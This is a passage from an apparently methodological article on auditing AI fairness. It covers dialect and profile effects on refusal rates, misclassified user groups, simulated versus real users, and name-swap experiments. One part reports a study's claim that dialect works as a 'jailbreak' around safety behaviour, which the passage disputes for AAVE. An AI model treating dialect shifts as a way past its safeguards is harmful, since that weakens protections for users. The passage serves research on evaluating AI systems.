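| AAVE instruction, no profile | 5% |
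| Singlish instruction, no profile | 0.7% |
| Profile states "Black" | 29% |
| Profile states "White" or "Singaporean" (average) | 19% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets around the model's safety behaviour. The counts support this for Singlish but not for AAVE, which had slightly more soft refusals than standard English without a profile. Refusals in AAVE look rare only when compared with refusals under the stated profiles.

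The cleanest result is that changing one word in the profile, from "White" to "Black", raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 points. But profiles that said "White" or "Singaporean" also had far more refusals than prompts without a profile. The profile mentions gender and a job as well as race, so the experiment can't show which part caused that increase. A profile with the same job but no race would have helped to separate the effect of race from the effects of the other details.

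The effect of dialect can also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), researchers rewrote whole test questions in African American English. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.5% in the social sciences and 18.2% in the humanities, a harm that an auditor who counted only refusals would miss.

A language model may also exaggerate a dialect when imitating it. For *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated how much texts contained features of African American English. GPT's continuations of tweets scored 0.99 on average, compared with −0.57 for the originals. For a collection of recorded speech, the scores were 1.18 and 0.18. Effects estimated from such text may therefore be larger than those real speakers experience.

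To check whether their filters were reacting to dialect or just to unusual text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard English prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by embeddings. For NSFW-T and Chicano English, dialect caused a far larger change than typos did. This control would suit many other audits. An auditor should also write each cue in several ways. Haq and Saldías used one sentence per dialect, so the effect of AAVE can't be separated from the effect of that sentence. Using one template per request type creates the same problem.

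### Misreading the user's group

An auditor who works with real conversations may have to infer each user's group from cues in the text. Random mistakes in these inferences make the gaps in failure rate between groups look smaller. The health assistant fails on 10% of medication questions from native speakers and 15% of those from second-language writers. If the groups are equally large and the auditor misclassifies 10% of native speakers and 20% of second-language writers, the apparent failure rates are 10.9% and 14.4%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5.

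Mistakes in the attribute that are related to failure can make the gap between groups look larger than it is. Suppose native speakers have a failure rate of 10%. Half of the second-language writers write fluently and also have a rate of 10%, while the other half have a rate of 20%, so the true gap is 5 percentage points. If the auditor recognises only the less fluent half and counts the rest as native speakers, the apparent rates are 10% and 20%, and the gap doubles to 10 points. Asking a sample of users which group they belong to would reveal mistakes in the attribute, whether or not they are related to failure.

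### Real and simulated users

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured a gap in failure rates between groups of real people. They recruited people in four countries to resolve problems with online orders by chatting with a customer-service agent based on GPT-4o. Each person attempted four tasks. In the United States, the agent failed in 49.4% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 60.6% for Black speakers of AAVE. The difference remained significant in a model that accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

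The gap was 8 points among people under 35 and 19 points among those aged 55 or older. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with age, but they tested the effect of dialect separately in each age group. Most groups had about 40 people, and the oldest group of AAVE speakers had 22. Even if all conversations were independent, the margin of error for the 10.5-point increase in the gap would be about 17 points, so it is uncertain whether the gap grows with age.

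Auditors often replace such participants with a language model that plays the user. The study's 18 tasks were chosen by the agent's success rate with a simulated user, with three tasks at each of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average of 50% is close to the agent's 50.6% success rate with real speakers of Standard American English, but well above its 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The simulated user had no assigned group, so an audit based on it would have missed the gap between the two groups of speakers.

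Even for Standard American English, there were large errors behind the match, because overestimates on some tasks cancelled underestimates on others. The typical error at a given level of difficulty was 11.7 points for these speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Simulation can also misestimate the effect of the task. The real success rate for all American participants was 31% on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and only 39% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. Some of this discrepancy is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each.

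Even when the simulated user is given a dialect or a profile, the estimated gap in failure rate between two groups can be wrong, because it equals the real gap plus the difference between the groups' simulation errors. If simulation makes the failure rate 2 points too low for one group and 10 points too low for the other, the estimated gap is off by 8 points, however many conversations the auditor simulates. The measured rate also depends on which model simulates the user. In a test on all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

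Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated conversations about the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models playing the user wrote between 309 and 2,102. Most simulated users also made fewer language errors, gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. The researchers warn that evaluations based on simulated users may be too optimistic. Such evaluations could also distort comparisons between groups. If incomplete or confusing messages cause more failures for second-language writers, a simulator that always writes clearly will understate the language gap.

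### The effect of a cue and the gap between groups

OpenAI found no significant effect of names on the quality of answers, while Seshadri and colleagues found an 11-point gap between real groups. These results would be compatible even if the studies had used the same tasks and measures. Swapping a name shows how the model responds to the name in an otherwise identical message. As Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, it can't capture differences in what people write about or how they write. A gap between real groups includes those differences, as well as any confounding by other attributes.

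The two results also call for different remedies. If the model responds to a name, hiding the name should help. If it misinterprets the way a group writes, hiding the name won't help, and the developer has to improve how the model handles that kind of writing.

An auditor can measure the effect of a user's name and the effect of how the user writes in one experiment. The auditor collects real messages from members of two groups who are trying to do the same tasks, then sends each message twice, once with a name typical of each group. Comparing the two names on the same messages gives the effect of the name, and comparing the two groups' messages under the same name gives the effect of how they write. In the additive model, the name and the writer's real group are separate attributes, and their interaction shows whether the name matters more for one group's messages. The experiment works only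 for the first message of a conversation, because what people write next depends on the answer they get.
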